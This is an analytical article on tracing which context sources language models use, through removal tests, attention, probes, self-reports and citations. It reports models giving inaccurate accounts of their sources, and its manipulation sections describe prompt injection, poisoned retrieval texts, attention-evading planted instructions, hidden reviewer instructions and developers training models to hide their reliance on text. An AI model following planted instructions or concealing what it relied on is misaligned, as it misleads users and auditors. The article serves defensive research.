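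Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as one run. AT2 performed about as well as a method like ContextCite, which fits each response separately using many removals, and it consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. Its advantage over averaged attention was largest where averaging worked badly, as with Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

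This makes it easier to test whether attention is an explanation, though it doesn't settle the question. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry show that a suitable combination of attention weights can predict the effects of removal, even where a plain average cannot. But a head with a high coefficient may not carry the information itself. It may only attend to the same places as the head that does.

AT2's training objective is a correlation computed separately for each response, and it stays the same if we multiply all the scores by ten. The objective therefore trains the coefficients to rank the sources of one response, but not to produce small scores when no source mattered. Used alone, AT2 is better suited to finding the most influential sentence than to deciding whether the model used the context at all.

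### When two sources are each enough

Removal works badly in the earlier Paris example, where a document states the answer and the model also knows it from training. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.99 with or without the document. The document then gets a score of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that ContextCite indicates the use of pretraining knowledge when it attributes a statement to no part of the context, but that inference would be unsafe here. If we could erase the fact from the model's weights and leave the document in place, the probability would also stay at 0.99. Pretraining knowledge would then score zero too, even though the model must have used at least one of the two sources.

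Real cases are rarely this exact, so the choice of scale matters. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the log-probability drops by only 0.02, but the log-odds that ContextCite uses drop by 1.1. A reader could call the same document irrelevant on one scale and mildly important on the other.

The problem also occurs within the context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers a question about a television season's release date. One passage states the date, and another contains an instruction to output that date. Either is enough to produce the answer, so removing only one has little effect.

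Random removal copes better than removing one sentence at a time, because it sometimes removes both. Suppose the model doesn't know the answer, m sentences each state it, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.99 if at least one of them remains and 0.01 otherwise. The log-odds are then 4.6 or −4.6. Removing a particular sentence matters only if all the others are gone too, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). With enough random removals, and before the penalty, ContextCite's weight for each sentence is therefore

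w = 9.2 / 2^(m−1)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many sources repeat the same information. With ten copies, the formula gives only a 3% chance that at least one of 32 random removals deletes them all.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit more evenly. Computing them means adding the sentences to the context one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each sentence raises the probability when added. Whichever copy comes first gets the whole increase of 0.98, so on average each of m copies gets 0.98/m.

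| Sentences that state the answer | Drop in probability when one is removed | ContextCite weight (log-odds) | Shapley value (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 9.2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the context, which is impossible for 200 passages. Researchers instead sample random orders, but this still takes a lot of computation for long contexts. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by scoring groups of passages, discarding low-scoring groups, and splitting the rest until single passages remain.

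The opposite approach, keeping one sentence and removing everything else, would also detect the copies, because each is sufficient alone. But it fails when an answer needs several sentences. Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither statement alone implies that Alice is taller than Charlie.

None of this solves the original Paris problem. Shapley values divide the increase that the context produces over an empty context. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 without a document, there is little or no increase to divide. Counting parametric knowledge as a source would require a version of the model that lacks the fact, and deleting text from the prompt cannot create one.

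Intervening inside the network might help identify the source. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the value vectors that selected heads read at a name and left the text unchanged. One could do the same at "Paris" in the document, using values from a sentence about Lyon. If the logit of "Lyon" rose, the heads must have been carrying the city's name from the document, even though the model could have answered without it. This would show that the model read the document, but not how much each of two agreeing sources contributed to the answer.

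### Different answers about the same word

The methods therefore differ most in the common case where the document and the model's training agree.

| Method | What it measures | Work for each new response | "Paris" when both sources are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | How the token's probability changes from one component to the next | About 20 seconds on one high-end GPU | Seven shares that add up to 0.99, with no standard to check them against |
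| AttriWiki probe | Whether the internal vectors resemble those of answers from the context or from memory | Almost none | Probably "contextual" |
| ContextCite | How much each sentence raises the log-odds of the response | 32 or more runs of the model | Close to zero for the document |
| AT2 | Which sources removal would probably affect most | Less than half a run | Possibly a high score, if the useful heads attend to the document |

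These results are compatible. ContextCite correctly predicts that the model would give the same answer without the document, and the probe may correctly detect that the model read the answer there. Removal is the better test for a company that is about to withdraw a document and wants to know which answers will change. A probe is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model ignores its retrieved passages, because a removal test can't distinguish a passage that the model ignored from one that it read but didn't need.

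Using both methods could identify some of the ambiguous cases. If a probe classifies an answer as contextual and removing the document has no effect, the model may have had two sufficient sources. But the decoy errors produce the same combination, because a passage that only mentions the answer can mislead the probe, and removing it has no effect. A developer would need to check the passage, or replace the value vectors at the answer word, before concluding that the model had used the passage.

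All four methods also require access that many users lack. TPA, AT2 and the probe need the model's internal values. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given response under a changed context, but some commercial services don't provide it.

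## Asking the model which source it used

Any user can ask a model where its last answer came from, and many systems have the model write citations as it answers. Neither method needs access to probabilities or internal vectors. But a model's report about its source is itself generated text, so its value as evidence depends on what process inside the model produces it and how often it is right.

### What a source report depends on

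Afendulev and colleagues studied how models produce such reports. They started from 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and authors, and for each model kept the facts it could recall. The model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then labelled the source of its answer as "context" (the document) or "knowledge". The four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, normally reported "context" when the document stated the answer, whether true or false, and "knowledge" when the document was irrelevant.

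A model could decide which source to report by rereading the document and checking whether the answer is there. It could also infer that "Tokyo" came from the document because that answer doesn't match its own knowledge. Or it could read a trace, meaning information about the source that the network stored while answering.

To tell these apart, the researchers edited the key-value cache, where software stores the keys and values that the attention layers compute for each token to avoid recomputing them. Later tokens get all their information about earlier text from this cache. A word's keys and values reflect the text before it, so the word "France" in a question has different keys and values after a document about France than after one about Canada. Researchers can therefore change what the model has stored about a question without changing its words. All the documents for a given fact had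 the same number of tokens, so entries from one run fitted exactly into another.

The first edits tested whether the models identify their source by rereading the document. After a model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", the researchers deleted the document's entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact, then asked which source the model had used. Every report was still "context", even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked. In the reverse test, a model answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers inserted a document stating that answer before asking about the source. Every report was still "knowledge".

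Next they paired two runs in which the model had given the same answer, such as "Paris", once after a supporting document and once after an irrelevant or neutral one. They copied the entries for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the run that supplied the entries. The edit didn't change the document, the words or the model's weights, so rereading and comparison with knowledge can't fully explain the reports, even together.

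The researchers then looked for the part of the cache responsible. At each layer they averaged the value vectors over the question, and separately over the answer, and took the mean difference between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents. This gives a direction d, and they shifted the stored values along it:

V′ = V ± α · d

With α = 1, the shift is as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run. The directions were fitted on some kinds of fact and tested on others, using only the two smaller models.

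| Edit made after the answer | Models | Reports that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace the document | All four | 0% |
| Copy the question and answer entries from a run with the same kind of document | All four | 0% |
| Copy them from a run with the other source report | All four | 100% |
| Shift the values along the fitted directions, α = 3 | Two smaller | 98.9–100% |
| Shift them along random directions of the same size | Two smaller | At most 1.1% |

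The result for fitted directions depends on a large shift. At α = 1, the shift changed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and document. A further test without amplification is more convincing. The researchers again copied all the question and answer entries but kept the recipient's own components along the fitted directions, this time for keys as well as values. Only 1.1% of reports changed on one model and none on the other. When they copied only those components, 97.9% and 100% changed. The fitted directions therefore account for nearly all of the transplant's effect on these pairs.

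The document edits and transplants also worked on Wikipedia paragraphs. Transplants there changed 97.2% to 100% of reports, and at least 98.4% of "context" reports stayed the same when the document was deleted or replaced.

### Evidence available or evidence used

These experiments show that the model's report depends on something the model computed while answering. They don't show whether that computation records which source the model used or only that the document contained relevant evidence. Afendulev and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

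When both runs gave the same true answer, copying only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports on three of the four models, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. The model processes the question before it answers, so the trace might record only which evidence was available. It could also include information about which source supplied the first answer token, because the researchers counted everything between the document and the answer as part of the question, including the last position before the answer, where the network computes that token.

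The same directions also affect the answer. When the researchers shifted the values along these directions during answering, with α = 2 and an instruction that favoured the other source, 71% and 51% of answers on the two models switched from the document to memory, and 85% and 73% switched from memory to the document. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except on one model, where they switched 24% to the document. The trace is therefore connected to the choice of source. However, a signal that relevant evidence is available could have the same effect, because it could lead the model to use the document.

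To separate whether a document was available from whether the model used it, the researchers kept the same false document and changed only the instruction, so the model answered from the document in one run and from memory in the other. Directions fitted on this contrast also changed many of the model's reports of which source it used. But the answers differed too ("Tokyo" in one run, "Paris" in the other), so the directions may partly reflect the answer rather than the source.

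The study also doesn't measure how accurate source reports are. The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report, so that they could attribute any change to their edits. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed in most cases, but only about 81% passed when one model was given irrelevant documents, because it often refused to answer. The expected report is also not necessarily correct. When the document says that the capital of France is Paris, the expected report is "context", but the model already knew the answer, and the study didn't establish which source it used. The study also used short dialogues and a single wording of the source question.

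If a user pastes an old answer into a new conversation without the document, the model has no access to the original trace in the cache, so it can only guess from the text which source it used.

### How accurate are the reports?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether a model accurately reports relying on a user's suggested answer. They asked factual questions with a suggested answer included, and told the model to end its response with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". They then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not followed the suggestion in the first place.

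This standard conflicts with the expected reports in the cache study. If a document states that the capital of France is Paris and the model would have said so anyway, Zhou and colleagues would count "none" as correct and "context" as an error. Anyone who scores source reports has to choose between these standards.

Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions a model credited and the share of suggestions that made no difference and were correctly left out. Guessing gives 0.50, and the eleven frontier models they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also credited 65% of those that made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

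These models may have internal traces like those in the cache study but not mention them. The smaller models in that study had to choose between two labels, and their instructions told them to use relevant documents. A model that adopts a user's wrong suggestion has no such instruction to cite.

Training can improve the reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. But a high overall score is weak evidence that the training worked, because a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76–0.89. The rule does well because models seldom give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. The better evidence comes from cases where the answer and the suggestion agree. In those cases,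 the trained models could still distinguish influential suggestions from the rest, while the rule is no better than guessing.

One trained model was still wrong in about one response in six, mostly because it confused agreement with dependence. Training only on users' suggestions also made reports about other kinds of information worse. Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not carry over to the final line, which is the part a user reads. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final line.

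In a long conversation, the context also contains the model's own earlier output. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from a user's. The models either repeated the second word of a pair or invented one, and were then asked who had supplied it. When asked immediately, they identified their own words every time. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, where guessing gives 50%. They were biased towards crediting the user, and one model attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 sessions. A model with this bias could make a mistake early in a conversation and later attribute it to the user.

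### Citations that a model writes beside its answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* applies the distinction between support and influence to written citations. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced it. For example, a model might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany when one document contains that fact and another describes Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is correct, but if the model answered from memory and then looked for a matching document, the citation is not faithful. Citing the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin" is neither correct nor faithful. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for supporting passages, so their citations can't be faithful except by coincidence.

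Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to write cited answers. They gave it questions from a standard set, each with five Wikipedia passages. As in the earlier Joker example, they then planted a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", in a different passage and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

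The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is too strong. The figure measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation. The model may also have kept its original citation, since Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence in their later version of the test, which may partly explain their much lower rates of 3% to 15%. They also used a different and much smaller model.

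They also ran a control without planted words, which showed that the raw citation rate can be misleading. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, compared with 100% in the control. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

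Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the base model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, so it could have missed smaller improvements. The reward depends on the answer and not on which passage the agent cites, so it doesn't encourage better citations.

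Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even a controlled planting test is open to another interpretation. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites the passage could just be following an instruction to cite where the answer appears. Deciding between the two interpretations requires evidence from inside the model.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* gave Llama-3.1-8B a relevant or irrelevant document and copied internal vectors between the two runs. It measured how strongly the model preferred an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. With "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" as the document, an early layer adds information to the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and attention passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the vector at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation. The vector at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most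 important.

This suggests that the model cites a document largely because the document and the question mention the same thing. It fits the cache study, where the stored state of the question also mattered more than that of the answer. Strengthening the components involved by a factor of 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, so citing is at least partly separable from answering. But the researchers didn't trace how the model computes the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They found the mechanism in one model with simple one-document prompts.

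### Comparing citations with measured influence

Another approach is to hide what a model cites and see whether its response becomes less probable. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that handle text, images, audio and video. After each response, the researchers asked the model to name the passages or time spans its response was based on. They then hid those parts, and separately hid the parts that had the largest effect when removed one at a time. The table shows how much more the log-probability per token dropped for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B than when the same number of random parts were hidden.

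| Input | Hiding what the model cited | Hiding what removal identified |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Video | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Document passages and images, whole response | 0.184 | 0.368 |
| Document passages and images, single sentences | 0.349 | 0.404 |

The cited parts always mattered more than random ones, so the citations are informative. They accounted for half of the measurable effect in whole responses based on documents and most of it in single sentences. A citation for one sentence therefore seems more trustworthy than a list of sources for a long answer, at least in this model.

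In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. Removing one of them had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. A reader checking the citations would have found nothing wrong. The example is weaker evidence against the model's citations than it seems, because the test counts a document as influential even if removing it changes only the citations. The cited document may also have had little effect because its information was available elsewhere.

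Models in search systems also read pages that they never cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the relevant pages in search logs with the pages cited in the answers. Using a statistical model, it estimated the chance that a typical conversation would have at least one missing citation as 10.5% for one family of models, 70.3% for another and 99.3% for a third. The expected number of missing citations ranged from 0.18 to 3.12. These figures are not rates of unfaithful citation, because a page the system opened didn't necessarily influence the answer. But the families differ so much that the length of a source list is a poor guide to how much a system read.

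### Features that return the quoted passage

Anthropic's citation feature uses software to extract the quoted text and gives its location as character positions in plain text, page numbers in a PDF, or block numbers in content the developer has divided. A reader can then check the claim without searching for the passage.

The guarantee covers only the quotation, not its influence on the answer. Anthropic also reports that in its evaluations the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotations. Relevance to the claim is a corroborative standard, so this comparison doesn't measure whether the model used the quoted passage.

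An uncited sentence also can't be assumed to come from the model's training. Developers can attach a title and background notes to a document, and Claude can read these but can't cite them. If the answer repeats a publication date from the notes, the date can't have a citation of its own, even though it came from the context. The documentation also says that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or no citations, and that developers should check each extracted value for one because the service doesn't guarantee it.

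## How attribution signals can be manipulated

Attribution matters most when someone has a reason to interfere with it. An attacker may want a planted instruction to go unnoticed, a publisher may want credit for answers its pages did not influence, and a company facing a copyright claim may want its model's copy gate to show little copying. The company can distort different signals from the other two because it controls the model's training, while they control only text.

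### Whoever trains the model

Many different gates fit the same output, so a developer can train for a particular gate and lose little accuracy. Suppose a developer wants a low gate and adds a penalty μλ to the usual loss, where μ is a small constant. By the earlier derivation, each training step now moves the gate's input z in proportion to

λ(1 − λ) · {[P_copy(w) − P_vocab(w)] / P(w) − μ}

The fraction measures how much better the copy branch predicts the next word than the vocabulary branch does, and the gate closes wherever the fraction is smaller than μ. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and a word has probability 0.92 under the copy distribution and 0.90 under the vocabulary distribution. The fraction is then 0.022, so a penalty of μ = 0.05 is enough to close the gate. Closing it completely lowers the word's probability only from 0.91 to 0.90, but it lowers the copy branch's responsibility from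 about one half to 0. For a rare name with a copy probability of 0.9 and a vocabulary probability of 0.001, the fraction is about 2 and the gate stays open. The penalty would therefore hide copying mainly where the backbone has already retrieved the word.

This is an inference from the mathematics, and no published study appears to have trained a copy gate to mislead. The closest result for gates is from Choi and colleagues, whose two labelling rules produced very different gates on the same news articles. But they weren't trying to keep the predictions fixed, and the summaries also differed.

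Experiments on attention provide better evidence of deliberate concealment. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues penalized models for attending to certain words, such as gendered pronouns in a task that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The models learned to put little attention on these words while still relying on them, and lost little accuracy. The altered attention also misled people who used it to judge whether a model relied on gender. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a penalty in the small model described earlier almost eliminated attention to a copied ending but not the ending's influence. Early layers can spread information from a word to neighbouring positions, so later layers can use the word without attending to it directly.

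A removal test can detect much of this manipulation because it doesn't depend on the gate or on attention. An auditor can put an invented fact in a document, ask the model about it, and then ask again without the document. If the answer disappears but the gate was near zero, the gate is not a usable record of copying in that model. The test requires one extra run per question and works only for facts that the model didn't learn in training.

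A developer could also train a model to pass removal tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a prediction by changing parts of the input. ContextCite is a version of LIME. The attacker trains a model that discriminates on real data but gives harmless-looking explanations, because the altered inputs don't look like real data and the model can behave differently on them.

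A language model could in principle learn to recognize a context with half its sentences missing, though Slack and colleagues did not test this. The general defence is to use only realistic inputs, but this usually requires a second model to generate them, and someone must check that model too. In retrieval systems, an auditor can avoid this extra work by removing a whole document, because a context with four documents looks as ordinary as one with five.

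Godey and Artzi hid the documents from the backbone, which limits the developer more directly. The vocabulary branch can then only guess the first token of an invented fact, so a developer who closed the gate would lose the answer. Hiding the documents lowers accuracy somewhat, although the loss was small when there were few documents. An outsider would also need the code and weights to confirm that the restriction was in place.

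### Whoever writes the documents

An attacker who can only write text has two goals, to control the answer and to avoid being identified as its source. The attacker can pursue the second goal by including a request not to be cited. In their work on TracLLM, Wang and colleagues planted false passages in the context and asked GPT-4o to cite the passages behind its wrong answer. When they added such a request to each planted passage, the share of cited passages that were planted fell from 88% to 50% on one question set, from 88% to 55% on another, and from 77% to 37% on a third. Newer models may resist such requests better, but the text a model reads can always influence the citations it writes.

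Attackers can also avoid identification through repetition, because removing one of several sufficient passages barely changes the output. Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction five times in long documents, and in a separate test added five false passages per question to a collection of millions. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, added methods based on attention. Each method had to pick the five texts most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of correct picks with Llama-3.1-8B, across three sets of questions for each attack.

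| Method | Planted instructions | False passages | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one text at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–464 |
| ContextCite with 500 removals | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |
| Gradients | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 | 1–11 |
| Averaged attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 | 1–3 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 | 1–4 |
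| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–44 |

TracLLM, which searches groups of texts, is guaranteed to find a whole set of texts if the answer appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. The set must be no larger than the number of texts TracLLM reports. The guarantee also assumes exact Shapley values, but the tested version estimates them from random orders. If an attacker plants more copies than TracLLM reports, the defender can delete the texts it found and search again until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Each search takes minutes on long documents, so this is practical for investigating an incident but not for checking every answer.

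AT2 did worse than plain averaged attention on false passages, although it had consistently done better in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads it learns to favour may not suit every task. They also show that repetition dilutes attention. Suppose m tokens match a query about equally well, with scores no more than Δ apart. The softmax can then give none of them a weight above

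1 / [1 + (m − 1) · e^(−Δ)]

With five equally good matches, Δ is 0 and no token can get an attention weight above 0.2. AttnTrace counters this by repeating its measurement on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the texts, so that fewer copies split the attention. Within each text, it averages the weights of only the five tokens that get the most attention, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops.

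### Text that draws little attention, and text in pieces

The AttnTrace paper also tests the method against an attack designed to evade it. An optimizer added 20 tokens to a planted text so that it would still control the answer but draw as little attention as possible. To make the attack easier, the text was placed at the end of the context, and AttnTrace could use attention from only one layer. The optimized text produced the wrong answer in 94% or 98% of cases, depending on where the extra tokens went, and AttnTrace identified it every time. When the optimizer was set only to reduce attention, and not to control the answer, the attack succeeded in 28% or 62% of cases, and AttnTrace identified the text in all of those too.

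These results suggest that a text can't easily control an answer without drawing the model's attention, at least in an ordinarily trained model. But the test used only 50 questions, one model of 8 billion parameters, and a single planted text among ten clean ones. The optimizer also reduced average attention over the whole planted text, rather than attention to the five most-attended tokens, which AttnTrace uses to score a text. And the experiments on forbidden words show that a developer can train a model so that its attention doesn't reflect influence, even if the author of a document can't separate the two.

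The researchers had more success when they divided each instruction into four segments and scattered them through the context, so that no segment was enough by itself. When AttnTrace picked five texts, 78% to 84% of its picks were malicious, and it found 77% to 87% of the malicious texts. With ten picks it found 88% to 98% of them, but more than half of the picks were not malicious. Current models mostly resist this kind of attack, so the researchers had to leave out the user's instruction to run the test.

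### Poisoned collections

Attackers can also poison the collection that a retrieval system searches. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a system called RAGOrigin to find the responsible texts after a user reports a wrong answer. It goes down the retriever's ranking in groups of five and asks the model the question with each group. It stops once half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer. Each text in those groups then gets three scores:

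- how similar it is to the question, according to the retriever
- how probable the question is, according to a small language model that has read only that text
- how probable the wrong answer is, according to the same model with the same text

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and divides the texts into two clusters. It labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

On one set of questions and nine kinds of attack, RAGOrigin labelled at least 98% of texts correctly. ContextCite labelled 64% to 76% correctly, wrongly flagging 24% to 36% of clean texts and missing 24% to 36% of poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors largely to ContextCite's reliance on a one-dimensional measure of contribution.

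That explanation seems incomplete, because each of RAGOrigin's three scores was at least 89% accurate when used alone. Redundancy is a more likely cause, because the attackers planted five texts per question, and ContextCite's weights shrink sharply when any one of several texts would be enough to produce the answer. The comparison also counts every text the attacker wrote as poisoned, including texts the retriever ranked too low for the model to read. ContextCite measures influence, so a weight of zero would be correct for such a text.

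Combining scores helps if an attack that defeats one doesn't defeat the others. RAGOrigin combines three scores, and when Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks designed to evade it, such as adding harmless text to a poisoned passage, its accuracy on the same questions stayed at 97% or higher. However, each score is computed for one text at a time. When Wang and colleagues ran RAGOrigin on instructions split into four segments, only about a third of its picks were correct.

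The RAGOrigin paper reports at least 96% accuracy in a test with pairs of texts that worked only together. But each text in that test began with the user's question, which kept the retrieval scores high. The split segments lacked that prefix. A better combination would include a method that considers texts jointly, such as TracLLM or AttnTrace, though it would require more computation.

Using another language model to detect poisoned texts can also introduce a new weakness. An earlier system, RAGForensics, did this and worked well on simple attacks. But in one attack that hid instructions in the poisoned texts, it missed 79% of those texts on one question set and 87% on another, apparently because the instructions manipulated the detecting model as well.

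### What documents could do to a copy branch

None of these tests involved a copy branch, but repetition should affect one too, because its position weights also come from a softmax. Suppose an ordinary document mentions "Paris" once, a publisher's page mentions it five times, and the copy branch gives all six positions the same score. The page then gets five sixths of the weight, even if it adds no information. A developer could compare documents by their highest-scoring position instead of their total, but then several genuine mentions would count no more than one. Removing the page would show that the model could give the same answer without it.

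Hiding the documents from the backbone should block many planted instructions, because the backbone can't follow instructions that aren't in its input. The copy branch could still copy their words into the answer. False facts would remain a problem, because the design is meant to copy answers from documents. The design also suits short factual answers better than summaries, which need a backbone that can read the text. These are inferences from the design and would need testing with real attacks.

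### Whoever perturbs the input

Someone who supplies the input may try to change the attribution without changing the answer. Sarpong and Commey summarize a result of this kind for gradients in networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For typical inputs, researchers constructed tiny changes that left the prediction nearly the same but greatly altered the gradient attribution.

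A small change in the inputs can shift all of the gradient attribution from one source to another with little or no change in the output. For example, a small ReLU network can compute max(a, b). With a = 1.001 and b = 1, the output is 1.001 and the gradient gives all the credit to a. Swapping the two values leaves the output at 1.001 but gives all the credit to b. This happens because the output changes continuously with the inputs, while its slope jumps where they are equal. Either input alone is nearly enough to produce the result, but the gradient credits only the larger one.

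The result only partly applies to text. Text is discrete, so the smallest change an ordinary user can make is to replace, add or delete a token, which is a large step for the network. Many language models also use smoother units than ReLUs, so their gradients can change quickly but don't jump as ReLU gradients do. An attacker who could edit the model's internal vectors could make tiny changes, but would also have easier ways to interfere, such as editing the cache to change which source the model reports.

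Gradients also identify sources poorly in long texts, even without an attack. In the table above, at most a third of the sources identified using gradients were correct, so an attacker would gain little by making them less accurate.

The standard defence is to average the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Near the point where a equals b, averaging gives a and b about half the credit each, and this split hardly changes when the inputs change. The method requires a separate run for every copy, and the result describes a neighbourhood of inputs instead of the exact input. In a language model, the noise has to be added to the token vectors, because a word can't be changed by a small amount of noise.

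### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

A model may give a wrong answer even when there is no attack. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model itself. They collected 100 wrong answers from each of their question sets with no attack present, and the check identified 97% of them as the model's own errors. They don't report how often the check would miss a real attack, which could happen if an attacker promotes a mistake the model already makes.

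If the wrong answer disappears when an investigator removes the documents, one of them probably caused it, but its author may not have intended that. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a Reddit joke was in the context. Wang and colleagues use this as an example of an error that attribution can trace to a particular comment. The joke's author wasn't attacking Google. To show intent, an investigator needs other evidence, such as invisible text or several near-identical passages that someone added on the same day.

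Intent is just as hard to establish from gate values. If an auditor plants invented facts and finds low gate values on the answers that repeat them, the developer may have trained the gate to hide copying. But an honestly trained model would produce the same pattern if its backbone had retrieved the facts before the gate ran. Telling the two cases apart would take evidence beyond the gate values, such as training records.

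Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit the investigation by reporting a correct answer as wrong, so that the operator traces it to honest documents and deletes them. They recommend that a person review each case before the operator deletes anything, which adds labour and delay.

### What an outsider can check

A regulator, a journalist or a customer may not want to rely on the developer's word. How much they can verify depends on what they have access to.

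| Signal | What an outsider needs | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a claim | The answer and the document | Whether the document supports the claim, whatever the model used |
| Removal test | The ability to change the documents and ask again | Whether the answer depends on a document, unless another source is also enough |
| Attention in a substitute model | The answer, the documents and any open model | Which passages are worth testing by removal |
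| Gate, responsibility or probe score | The model's code and weights | That the model really produces the reported number, but not that the number identifies the source |
| The model's own source report | A conversation with the model | Only that the model gave this report |

Removing a document is the strongest of these checks on what influenced an answer. Outsiders can do it without the model's probabilities by comparing the wording of the answers with and without the document. Wang and colleagues found that TracLLM still worked with such a comparison. But many commercial search products choose the documents themselves and don't let users remove any, so outsiders can't run the test unless the company provides a way.

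Using a substitute model to choose which texts to remove reduces the number of removals needed. Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers that GPT-5 had produced under attack. The planted instructions had controlled GPT-5's answer in 60% of cases, and this fell to zero after the researchers deleted the five texts that AttnTrace picked. The attention weights came from a different model, so they can't show what happened inside GPT-5. They did identify the right texts to remove, but the evidence that those texts mattered comes from the effect of removing them.

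The same approach can work on a single document. Nikkei found that papers from 14 universities contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review one such paper, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, using Llama-3.1-8B, searched the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. A conference organizer could then delete that passage and request another review to see whether the recommendation changes.
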